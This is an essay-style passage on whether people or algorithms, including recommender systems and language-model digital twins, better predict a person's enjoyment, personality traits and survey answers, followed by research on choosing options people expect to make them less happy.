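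Gilbert thinks that people differ less than they suppose. In Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy*, he points out that everybody likes ice cream more than gall-bladder surgery, though he accepts that other people are a poor guide to something like a favourite number. The ice cream example gives his view only limited support, because people usually choose between similar options, such as two desserts. Average reactions to those may be so close that personal taste decides which one is better.

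Asking more people helps up to a point. The average report of $n$ strangers has an error variance of $\tau^2(1 + 1/n)$, so a large crowd removes almost half of the error variance of a single stranger's report. The rest comes from how the person's own tastes differ from the average. To reduce it, she would need to find people who share her tastes.

Recommender systems that use collaborative filtering automatically predict how someone will rate an item from the ratings of people whose past ratings resemble hers. *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends* describes such systems as a technological substitute for asking friends with similar tastes. They also have an advantage over a friend's advice, because people can't ignore those ratings while the system works out the forecast.

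People tend to discount what others report about an experience when predicting how they would feel themselves. Walsh and Ayton asked 639 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine being diagnosed with kidney disease and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of the disease and its treatment. Another learned only that ten patients with the condition, which was not named, reported an average happiness of 6.5. A third group received both pieces of information. Those given only the patients' average made the highest predictions, though still significantly below 6.5. Those given only the description made the lowest, and those given both fell in between. Nobody in the study developed the disease, so the patients' average only estimates how the participants would have felt. Still, it is hard to justify giving that average less weight after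 reading a description of the disease.

### Predicting which jokes someone will find funny

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. They chose jokes because the task should favour humans. The recommender did better than strangers, friends and family members. *It's No Joke*, which quotes a Forbes article about the research, reports that in one study with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, the algorithm picked correctly 61% of the time and the humans 57%. Many of the pairs were spouses or close friends, and most had known each other for more than five years.

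The algorithm's lead of four percentage points is small, but it is surprising that a spouse does no better than the algorithm. A husband has heard his wife laugh at hundreds of things, but he probably also oversimplifies her sense of humour or confuses it with his own. The algorithm only uses how she and others rated particular jokes.

However, the humans in this study were predicting somebody else's reaction. It is difficult to see how the person who was going to hear the joke could have taken part, since she can't say how funny she will find a joke without hearing it. An earlier comparison on the film site MovieLens had the same limitation. It found that collaborative filtering predicted members' ratings better on average than other members who worked from the same profiles. These results show that algorithms can predict a person's reactions better than other people can, but she might still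 predict them better than the algorithm.

### The MovieLens experiment

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, made the missing comparison between people's predictions and an algorithm's. They used MovieLens, a non-commercial site where members rate films from half a star to five stars and receive recommendations. Between March 2023 and May 2024, its homepage asked members whether they had seen a particular film. Members who said no could then predict how they would rate it. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts but made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these forecasts, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months.

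Chen and colleagues compared these 551 forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three models that they trained themselves, using up to 33 million ratings:

- Matrix factorisation describes each member and each film by 64 numbers, fitted so that a member whose numbers match a film's gets a high predicted rating.
- The item-neighbourhood model starts from the member's and the film's average ratings. It then adjusts the prediction according to how the member rated the 20 most similar films.
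- The combined model is a regression that uses all the other predictions along with facts about the film and the member. It learned from how other members in the study later rated their films.

The trained models could use everything the member had rated up to the moment of the forecast. When they used only a monthly snapshot of the ratings, the correlation between matrix factorisation's predictions and the later ratings fell from .54 to .42, mostly because the snapshot left out new members. A study that tested only the snapshot version would have exaggerated how much better people are than the models.

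| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Pairs of films in the right order | Average miss, in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | .69 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Combined model | .59 | 66% | 0.72 |
| Item neighbourhood | .56 | 67% | 0.73 |
| Matrix factorisation | .54 | 64% | 0.73 |
| MovieLens's own prediction | .34 | 56% | 0.84 |
| The film's average rating | .25 | 62% | 0.86 |

The person's forecast had the highest correlation with the later rating and the smallest average miss. Its correlation was 0.10 higher than the combined model's (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). Unlike the transplant patients, members showed almost no bias overall. Their later ratings averaged 0.02 stars below their forecasts, while MovieLens's predictions averaged half a star too high. Members who said they were very sure were somewhat too optimistic.

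Part of a member's advantage could come simply from knowing that she rates films generously or that a certain film is supposed to be a masterpiece. So Chen and colleagues removed the part of each rating that the member's and the film's averages could explain. The remainder is roughly how well the film suits that member. Members' own forecasts correlated .63 with it, compared with at most .47 for the models. Members seem to know something about how well a film will suit them that their ratings don't contain. They may have disliked the trailer, or heard about the film from a friend whose taste they trust.

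Chen and colleagues also found that adding a member's forecast about the film being predicted to the combined model reduced the model's mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) by 26%. Adding the models' predictions to the person's forecast brought a much smaller improvement, which could have been due to chance. A site can't get the same benefit by learning once how a member's expectations differ from its own predictions, because summaries of her earlier forecasts about other films, even summaries weighted towards similar films, made no detectable difference.

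### Where the models catch up

The person's lead is much less certain for ranking films, which is the main thing a recommender has to do. Members ordered 72% of pairs correctly, and the trained models ordered 64% to 67% correctly. That difference could be due to chance, because only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films. MovieLens's own predictions were clearly worse than the members'. They ordered 56% of pairs correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

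The .34 in the table understates how well the site's recommender can tell good films from bad ones in general. Most of the 551 films came from the hundred that the site ranked highest for each member, so its predictions for them were nearly all high and close together. Those predictions correlated only .21 with later ratings, compared with .54 for 60 films from a broader selection. Testing a recommender on its own top candidates is still fair, since those are the films it has to choose between. Even on the broader selection, the members' own forecasts did better, correlating .84 with their later ratings.

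On old and popular films, the trained models predicted a person's ratings as well as she did or slightly better. The evidence comes from an unusual set of 238 cases in which a member said she hadn't seen a film that she had rated at least a month, and typically about four years, earlier. Her forecast correlated .67 with the old rating, compared with .70 for matrix factorisation and .73 for the item-neighbourhood model. These members had typically rated almost 2,000 films, and the films had typically received almost 19,000 ratings. But for the third of films in the main sample with the fewest ratings, the person predicted better than matrix factorisation, with a correlation of .65 compared with .41.

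The models may also do better over longer periods. When at least 90 days passed between forecast and rating, the members ordered 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for matrix factorisation and 73% for the item-neighbourhood model. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only 27 members and the members still had the higher correlation. One possible explanation is that some of what people know about a film reflects their current mood or interests, which fade, while a model built on years of ratings captures tastes that last.

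There is room for both to improve. When members rated the same film twice, about three years apart, the two ratings correlated .86.

### Did the members predict their enjoyment or their ratings?

Members mostly chose to watch films they expected to like. They later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of forecast that members rarely followed with a rating. The correlation for members' own forecasts rose to .75, while the models' stayed at about .53. The correction assumes that, among otherwise similar forecasts, members are equally likely to record a rating whether or not they liked the film. That may not be true, because members have to watch the film elsewhere and then return to MovieLens to rate it, and they might not bother if it was forgettable.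 An experiment that assigned films to people would avoid this problem.

Two findings count against another worry, that members made their forecasts come true by sticking to what they had said. The correlation between a person's forecast and rating was still .69 when at least 30 days separated them, by which time most people would have forgotten the number. When members had rated the film years before making the forecast, the forecast can't have influenced the rating, although a faint memory of the film might have influenced the forecast. Research on feelings also suggests that the pressure to be consistent is weak. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, a replication study, mentions an experiment in which students predicted how they would feel about a grade, received it in the same session, and reported feelings that differed a lot from their predictions.

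A harder problem is that the later rating is also a statement by the same person. The site has only a member's judgment after the film, which is closer to remembered utility than to a record of how she felt during it. Suppose she admires slow, serious films but is bored while watching them. She expects to give one four and a half stars, and afterwards she does. She has predicted her rating exactly, but not how much she would enjoy the film. A model trained on her ratings would make the same mistake, but she has an advantage in predicting the rating, because how she wants to see herself affects both her forecast and her rating. Nobody has measured how large this advantage is. To find out, researchers would have to collect reports during the film, as Villinger and colleagues did with meals, and see whether the person still predicts better than the model.

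The members were also film enthusiasts who chose to answer a question that almost everyone else ignored. They had far more practice at predicting whether they would enjoy a film than most people have at predicting life with a new job or an illness. It is also relatively easy for people to predict how much they will enjoy a film, because the title and trailer reveal a good deal about what watching it will be like.

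They may also be a favourable case for recommenders, given how many ratings exist, but the models in this study were standard. None was a language model that had read a member's messages or reviews, or talked to her about what she likes. Chen and colleagues suggest testing language-model recommenders next. Such a system might pick up some of the information that ratings lack, such as a member's comment that she hated the trailer.

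No published study seems to have tested this yet. The closest work uses digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gives a model a participant's background and up to seven messages the participant has already rated, then has it predict the participant's rating of a new message. The study treats the participant's actual rating as the correct answer, so it measures how well the model predicts that rating but not whether the participant could have predicted it better.

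More personal data does not always make predictions more accurate. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins, which are language models simulating particular people, scored .748 for accuracy with a person's complete survey data and .746 with only demographic facts such as age. Random answers scored .629. The twins answered survey questions, and language models have improved since, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a year of someone's conversations. It suggests that a test should check whether a model's accuracy comes from information about the person or about people like her.

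### How much weight should a person's own forecast get?

A weighted average can combine the person's forecast with the algorithm's, so nobody has to choose between them. The best weights depend on how large each forecast's errors are and whether the two tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Let $y$ be how much the person will actually enjoy something. Her own forecast is $y + e_s$ and the model's is $y + e_m$. Assume both are unbiased, so that each error averages zero. The errors have standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_m$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. If her forecast gets weight $w$ and the model's gets $1 - w$, the combined forecast is wrong by $we_s + (1-w)e_m$, and the variance of this error is

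$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_m^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_s\sigma_m$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w\sigma_s^2 - (1-w)\sigma_m^2 + (1-2w)\rho\sigma_s\sigma_m = 0$$

and solving for $w$ gives the best weight on the person's own forecast:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_m^2 - \rho\sigma_s\sigma_m}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_m^2 - 2\rho\sigma_s\sigma_m}$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the two forecasts always differ by the same amount, so this value of $w$ gives a minimum.

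Take a model that is much better than the person, with $\sigma_s = 1$ and $\sigma_m = 0.5$. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on her forecast is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. So if the model predicts three stars and she predicts four, the best forecast is 3.2. Her typical error is twice as large as the model's, and including her forecast still reduces the mean squared error by a fifth. The benefit depends heavily on the correlation:

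| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person's forecast | Reduction in the model's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.8 | -0.33 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, her forecast does not help someone who already has the model's. This happens whenever $\rho = \sigma_m/\sigma_s$. Her error then equals the model's error plus some unrelated noise, as it would if she had looked up the model's prediction and misremembered it. MovieLens members could have done something like this, since the site displays its predictions elsewhere, but they mostly didn't. Their forecasts matched the site's prediction to the nearest half star 14.9% of the time, and Chen and colleagues calculated that 13.1% would match by chance.

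The negative weight in the last row can make sense if publicity inflates both forecasts, hers more than the model's. When she predicts a much higher rating than the model does, publicity has probably inflated the model's prediction too, so the best forecast is lower than either. I would not expect anyone to use a negative weight in practice without a lot of data, because a small mistake about the correlation could make the forecast worse.

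In the published MovieLens results, after rescaling, the person's forecast had a mean squared error of 0.748, the combined model 0.921, and the two together 0.685. If the two were combined by a simple weighted average, these numbers would imply a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors and a weight of about two thirds on the person's forecast. Both estimates are approximate because Chen and colleagues used a more flexible regression. They still show that a person's forecast can improve a model's a good deal even when the two are often wrong about the same films.

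The formula assumes unbiased forecasts, but the transplant patients' forecasts were biased. A constant bias is easy to correct. If patients expect a gain of 25 points and on average get 15, a doctor can tell the next patient to expect about ten points less than she predicts. The correction requires a record of what earlier patients expected and how they then felt. MovieLens can collect thousands of such records, but few people have predicted how much they would enjoy a career and then reported, years later, how much they did.

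## Can an algorithm judge a person's traits and opinions better than that person's own answers?

The MovieLens study could compare people with models because both were predicting the rating a member would give after seeing the film. Research on personality and opinions often has no such later event to predict. In those studies, researchers ask people to fill in a questionnaire, have an algorithm guess the answers, and call the algorithm accurate when its guesses match. Because the person's own answers are the standard, no algorithm can be more accurate than they are. If a woman rates herself as outgoing and the model rates her as shy, researchers count the model's rating as wrong, even if everyone who knows her would call her shy.

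To find out whether a person or a model rates her traits more accurately, researchers need to check which rating better predicts an outside criterion, such as how much she talks at a party.

### The Facebook Likes study

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used both kinds of test. Its 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). A model predicted each volunteer's scores from the Facebook pages they had liked. Its predictions correlated .56 with self-ratings, compared with .49 for ratings by Facebook friends. Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* reports that the model needed 10 Likes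 to outperform a colleague, 70 to outperform a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

The gap between the model's correlation of .56 and the friends' .49 is modest. *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, which one of the paper's reviewers wrote for Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, converts the correlations into percentages. If you rate yourself above average on a trait, the model will guess so 78% of the time and your friends 74.5%. That conversion treats each trait as having only two levels. If scores follow a bell curve, the same correlations imply about 69% and 66%. The model also had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to questionnaire scores, while the friends filled in a ten-item form with no such training. The friends' ratings still correlated .42 with self-ratings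 after controlling for the model's predictions, so the friends had noticed things that the Likes didn't reveal.

Other studies have mostly found weaker predictions. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of .30 between computer predictions and self-reports across 42 studies. For human judges, the average ranged from .38 for neuroticism to .57 for openness. The computer and human studies used different people and data, so their averages are not directly comparable, but the Likes result looks unusually good for a computer prediction.

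The second test could show whether the model did better than people's own ratings. Youyou and colleagues used self-ratings, friends' ratings and the model's trait scores to predict 13 other facts about the volunteers. The model's scores predicted four of them better than self-ratings did: substance use, field of study, Facebook activity and social network size. The two did about equally well on political attitudes and on other features of the network. Self-ratings did better on the rest, including depression, impulsivity, physical health and life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is the outcome closest to welfare, and the only one on which the model failed to beat the friends' ratings.

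Most of these outcomes, including substance use, were self-reported. So the study compared two ways of predicting what volunteers would say about their drug use, one based on a personality questionnaire and the other on Likes. It did not find that the model's predictions were more accurate than the volunteers' own accounts. Likes may also reflect things that have little to do with personality. Someone who likes several engineering pages may well be studying engineering, and that can affect their predicted trait scores. The abstract of a University of Cambridge seminar, *Predicting Psychology from Social Media Data*, went much further, claiming that "the computer knows you better than you know yourself".

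### What other people judge better

People misjudge some of their own traits more than others. In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, their friends and strangers who had just met them, then gave the 165 people behavioural tests. Self-ratings were the best predictor of behaviour related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, which is hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where self-image can distort self-ratings. For extraversion, which is easy to observe, all three groups did about equally well.

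An algorithm with a long record of someone's behaviour might share the friends' advantage in judging traits that people like to flatter themselves about. Life satisfaction seems more like anxiety, since much of the evidence is private, and that would fit the model's poor results on it.

Some self-judgments can't be wrong in the same way. *Personality Data*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives self-esteem as an example of a trait on which self-reports are true by definition. A man who thinks well of himself has high self-esteem, whatever his friends say. His opinion of himself is the trait that other people are trying to estimate. The constitutive view treats a person's preferences about her own life the same way.

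Job applicants have strong reasons to flatter themselves, so hiring is a good setting for testing whether an algorithm can judge people better than their own answers do. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) studied 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro, 45 of whom were applying for jobs at a bank. Each filled in a personality questionnaire and then answered at least 15 open questions from a chatbot, which scored the Big Five personality traits from the text. On the questionnaire, applicants rated themselves higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness than similar people who weren't applying did. The chatbot's scores showed no detectable difference between the two groups.

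However, the chatbot's scores did not predict education, while self-reported conscientiousness did. No score of either kind significantly predicted job level. A randomly generated score would resist flattery perfectly, so that resistance is of little use if the score doesn't measure the trait, and the chatbot's neuroticism scores were almost unrelated to the questionnaire's. I would not read too much into one small study, since education and job level depend on much besides personality. Dukanovic and Krpan also describe an earlier study in which a chatbot's trait scores improved predictions of undergraduates' grades beyond what self-reports could do.

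### What "85% as accurate" means

Digital twins have produced more impressive results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

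*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people, points out that this figure is a ratio, not a raw agreement rate. The twins gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. When participants took the survey again after two weeks, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers, a measure of test-retest reliability. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.85. The division adjusts for reliability because a twin can hardly be expected to match answers that the person wouldn't give again.

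But this ratio starts well above zero. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 questions that were too similar to the interview. They also tried giving the model each person's answers to the other survey questions. The last two columns below are calculated from their raw figures.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the possible improvement |
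|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for every participant, without learning anything about them, would be 75% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. The last column therefore shows each method's improvement over that guess, as a share of the improvement that the second answers achieve. The interview provides half of that improvement, while demographic facts provide almost none. The interview result is substantial, but it is further from a copy of the person than 87% suggests.

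The same caution applies to *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which built digital twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% when people answered again themselves, a ratio of about 88%.

### How much a twin captures about the individual

A twin can match many of a person's answers because people resemble each other. To test whether twins also capture how people differ, researchers can check whether people who gave higher answers to a question have twins who gave higher answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with the *Twin-2K-500* participants and their twins, who answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Twins with complete survey data had almost the same accuracy as twins with only demographic facts. Their correlation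 across people was higher but still averaged only .20, compared with .15 for twins with demographic facts and .08 for a model with no information about the person.

Many studies that report high correlations compare one person at a time with her digital twin, checking whether their answers rise and fall together from question to question. Most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model that gave everyone the same typical profile would do well on this measure, though it couldn't tell any two people apart. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both within each person and across people for several language models on 17 tasks. The correlations within a person were medium to large. Across people, most were below .30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

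Park and colleagues' results show the same gap. On the Big Five, the within-person correlation was .83 for twins given an interview and .73 for twins given only demographic facts. Across people, the interview twins' trait scores correlated .56 with the participants' own, compared with .86 when the participants retook the test. The .56 equals the figure from Facebook Likes a decade earlier, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because the two studies used different questionnaires and the Likes model was trained on other volunteers' scores. Still, even with two hours of conversation and a far more capable model, self-ratings are not easy to predict.

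Recent twins do seem to contain real information about individuals. With both the interview and the survey answers, Park and colleagues' twins agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic twin, which had no personal data, 64% of the time. Twins with only demographic facts did the reverse, agreeing with the person 61% of the time and with the generic twin 75%. This is a better result than Peng and colleagues found, probably for two reasons. The language model was newer, and it was predicting answers to attitude questions from other attitude questions, while Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new material. Some of the interviews also gave answers away. They stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, though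 they had designed the study and collected the data before that.)

The twins did much worse when participants made choices with real money. In five economic games, with decisions such as how much to give a stranger, none of the twins predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. Within each game, the interview twins' choices correlated .11 with the participants', while the participants' own choices in two rounds correlated .44 with each other. A person's account of her life and values is apparently little help in predicting how much money she will share.

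### Averaging out a bad day

A model could in principle do better than a person's own second answer. Suppose a woman is unsure whether most people can be trusted. She says yes on 80% of days and no on the other 20%, depending on her mood and what she has just read in the news. The chance that she gives the same answer on two separate days is

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will match her answer 80% of the time. The model's accuracy divided by her consistency is 0.80/0.68, or 118%. Test-retest reliability is therefore not an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Two of her answers can disagree because either one was atypical, while the model's prediction stays the same, so only her answer can cause a mismatch.

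The model doesn't have to see her answer the same question many times. Suppose that several questions measure one underlying attitude, each with its own unrelated noise, and that any two answers correlate $r$ across people. A single answer then correlates $\sqrt{r}$ with the attitude, and the average of $k$ answers correlates

$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

If $r$ is .6, this is .77 for one answer and .94 for the average of five. So five of her other answers could be a better guide to her attitude than her answer to the question itself. In that case, an algorithm would improve on what she said today using only what she said on other occasions.

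Current twins are a long way from this. Park and colleagues used a standard statistical correction to estimate how well their simulations would have done without the noise. The interview twins' correlation with people's Big Five scores rose only from .56 to .61, while a twin that captured everyone's stable traits would score 1. People's inconsistency therefore explains little of what the twins get wrong about personality. The twins gave the same answer on a second run about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for people, but this doesn't show that their answers were accurate, since a model that answered "agree" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

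Averaging can also remove opinions a person really holds. The woman might support higher taxes in general but oppose inheritance tax, because her parents own a farm and she has seen what it would cost them. A model that pools her answers will predict that she supports inheritance tax too, and count her actual answer as a slip. It will make the same mistake if she changed her mind last week after reading a good argument. Her answers alone don't show whether she slipped or made an exception she had thought about, but she can usually explain which it was.

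Twins may even correct errors that people make. People are often reluctant to cause harm by acting, and in one vaccine scenario about 45% typically refuse the vaccine. Zhang and Ma found that twins built on five different language models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. But almost all the twins gave the same answer, whoever they were supposed to represent, so the result looks more like a general tendency of language models than evidence of what each person would decide without that bias after thinking it over.

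### Predicting an answer and judging what is good

Some errors don't average out because people make them every time. Suppose a miserable man tells every survey that he is very happy, because he would be embarrassed to complain. He will say so again in two weeks, and his other answers will be just as cheerful. A perfect digital twin of him would give the same answers and score 100% for accuracy, but nobody reading them would find out that he is miserable. The test-retest figure wouldn't reveal this either, because it measures whether he repeats his answers.

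Data from outside the questionnaire, such as reports of his mood several times a day or his wife's opinion, might expose the problem. But someone would still have to decide that this data was better evidence of how his life was going than what he said about it. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of people's behaviour, such as their everyday computer use, to make simulations more accurate. These records could help predict what he will do, but his behaviour may be as misleading about his happiness as his answers.

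On the constitutive view, the twin would need to predict the man's informed preferences, but the survey questions asked for people's opinions as they stood. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to record a person's answer and the twin's prediction, give the person the relevant information and time to consider it, and then ask again. If the twin's prediction matched the later answer better than the person's first answer did, the twin would have anticipated the person's informed preference better than the person had.

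## When people choose what they expect to make them less happy, is that a mistake?

People sometimes end up less happy than they could have been because they mispredicted how they would feel, and a better forecast could have helped them. But a person may also take one job while expecting that another would make her happier. Even a perfect forecast might only confirm her expectation, so if she is making a mistake, it must be about how much her happiness matters.

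In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues measured how often people choose the option they expect to make them less happy. They surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Each person considered between one and ten of 13 hypothetical choices. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on work nights and an otherwise similar job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows about six hours of sleep. Most people said which option they would choose in each case and which would give them greater well-being. Some versions of the well-being question asked about happiness and others about satisfaction with life.

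| Expected to be happier with | Would choose | Denver patients | Telephone survey | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep | More sleep | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| More money | More money | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| More sleep | More money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| More money | More sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The student figures leave out the 8% who expected no difference in happiness. Across all the choices, the option people said they would choose matched the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. Almost everyone whose answers differed about the two jobs expected to be happier in the one that allowed more sleep but would choose the one that paid more. Answers showed the same lean towards money in all seven choices between money and something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute.

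Agreement between choice and expected happiness was highest, at 95%, when students chose between an apple and an orange. It was much lower for some decisions that students named as important in their own lives. Among students who expected a difference in happiness between following their passion and a more practical career, 35% thought they would be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career. Only 3% did the reverse.

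### Why bad forecasts and noise don't explain the gap

Benjamin and colleagues compared choices with predicted happiness because people have only their predictions to go on when they choose. A student who underestimates how tired he will be on six hours of sleep will make the same error when he predicts his happiness and when he chooses a job. The error may lead him to the wrong job, but it does not explain why he would choose the job he expects to make him less happy.

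The same reasoning gives a test of whether people want anything besides happiness. Write a person's utility as

$$U(H(X), X)$$

where $H$ is her predicted happiness and $X$ is everything else about an option, such as the sense of purpose it would give her. Purpose can raise utility through $H$, by making her happier, or directly, if she wants it for its own sake. If she wants only happiness, the direct effect is zero. Her happiness ranking should then predict her choice, and her ranking of the options on purpose should add nothing.

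The students also ranked the options on 11 aspects of life besides their own happiness, and some of these helped predict their choices. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status had the largest effects. But happiness was by far the best single predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in choices by itself, while the other 11 aspects together explained 21%, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41%. They made more difference in the choice between passion and a practical career, where adding them raised the share explained from 24% to 37%.

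Noise in the students' happiness ratings could falsely make purpose seem to matter for its own sake, because their purpose ratings may pick up some of the happiness that the happiness ratings missed. Benjamin and colleagues had 230 of the students retake the survey weeks or months later, and used the differences between their answers to estimate the noise. They then added simulated noise to the data, observed how the estimates changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. The estimated effect of happiness rose from 0.46 to 0.59. The effects of purpose, control, family happiness and status also rose slightly, so noise doesn't explain why they appeared important.

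Asking the same person both questions may exaggerate the gap, because it invites her to look for a difference. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap in the share favouring an option was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. Weakness of will may also contribute to the gap. In 28% of cases, people said they would want to choose a different option from the one they expected to choose. But the other aspects still helped predict choices when Benjamin and colleagues left those cases out.

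### Other aims, or too much weight on money?

One explanation of the remaining gap is that people have aims other than feeling good. Many students said they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or against long-term goals such as a successful career. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students about any choices that went against their own predicted happiness, only 7% called them mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. In a pilot question, students compared a world with the political and economic freedoms that American women have gained since the 1970s to a world without them. Some chose the world with these freedoms although they expected to be happier without them, and significantly fewer did the opposite, a difference that is hard to explain by carelessness about happiness.

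The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues have a less flattering explanation, which they call "lay rationalism". They think people give too little weight to how they expect to feel and too much to considerations that seem rational, such as payoffs and anything expressed in numbers. An extra $60,000 a year is easier to justify to oneself or one's parents than being less tired, which is harder to put a figure on. This would explain why people lean towards money, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they choose a sense of purpose or their family's happiness, which are hard to count.

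Hsee's explanation could still be right even though few students admitted to a mistake. Someone who took the money because it seemed sensible will probably still think so when a researcher asks. A better test would be to give people reasons to doubt that money is worth so much to them and see whether they choose differently.

In *Is Money Overrated?* (2026), Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião surveyed 2,775 people, who expected a 20% rise in income to increase their life satisfaction by an average of 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. They showed a randomly chosen group research that puts the average effect at about one point. Reading it lowered that group's expectations for themselves to 4.2 points, compared with about 7 in the other group. It also made them slightly less willing, by 0.09 standard deviations, to work 20% longer hours for 20% more pay.

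People probably overvalue money, partly because they expect too much satisfaction from it. But this is a forecasting error, and the information had similar effects on what people would choose and on which option they thought would satisfy them more, with no sign that it closed the gap between the two answers. Together, the two studies make the lean towards money look worse for anyone who wants only to be satisfied with life, because people seem to expect too much from money and then choose it more often than even those expectations would justify.

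Whether that is a mistake depends on what the money is for. A father who takes the tiring job to pay for his daughter's medical treatment has a good reason other than his own happiness. A single man who takes it with no plans for the extra money, even though he expects to be less happy, looks more like a case of lay rationalism.

### Choosing a hospital

Choosing a hypothetical job has no consequences, so in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues studied a real decision. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a national matching programme uses these rankings to assign them to posts. The study surveyed 561 students shortly after they submitted their rankings. For each of their top four choices, the students predicted their own happiness and satisfaction, as well as other aspects such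 as prestige and their spouse's happiness.

According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the students' rankings agreed with their predicted happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some students preferred a more prestigious hospital, or one in a place their spouse liked. Benjamin believes that they knowingly gave up some happiness for other goals. This is plausible, since many had been thinking about the decision for years. But people can think about a decision for years and still be prone to lay rationalism, and prestige is the kind of advantage that looks good on paper. The students had also already committed to their choices when they predicted their happiness. If that tempted them to predict that they would be happiest where they had chosen to go, the true gap between their choices and their expected happiness is larger than the rankings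 show.

### What people want most

For a more recent study, *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked about far more aspects of well-being, 126 in all, and collected over a million choices from 3,358 online respondents. Respondents first rated each aspect of their own lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those levels, such as four more points of one aspect or five more of another. The main estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who answered questions about every aspect.

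The model assumes that a person prefers a change of $\Delta w_j$ points in aspect $j$ to a change of $\Delta w_k$ points in aspect $k$ when

$$M_j\,\Delta w_j > M_k\,\Delta w_k$$

apart from some random error. Here $M_j$ is the aspect's marginal utility, or how much one more point of it is worth to her. Someone who is indifferent between one more point of health and four more points of excitement has a marginal utility for health four times as high.

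| Aspect | Marginal utility compared with the average aspect |
|---|---|
| Your children's health (parents only) | 67 times |
| Most other top aspects of family, money and health | 5 to 20 times |
| Standard survey measures of happiness and life satisfaction | 1.6 to 2 times |

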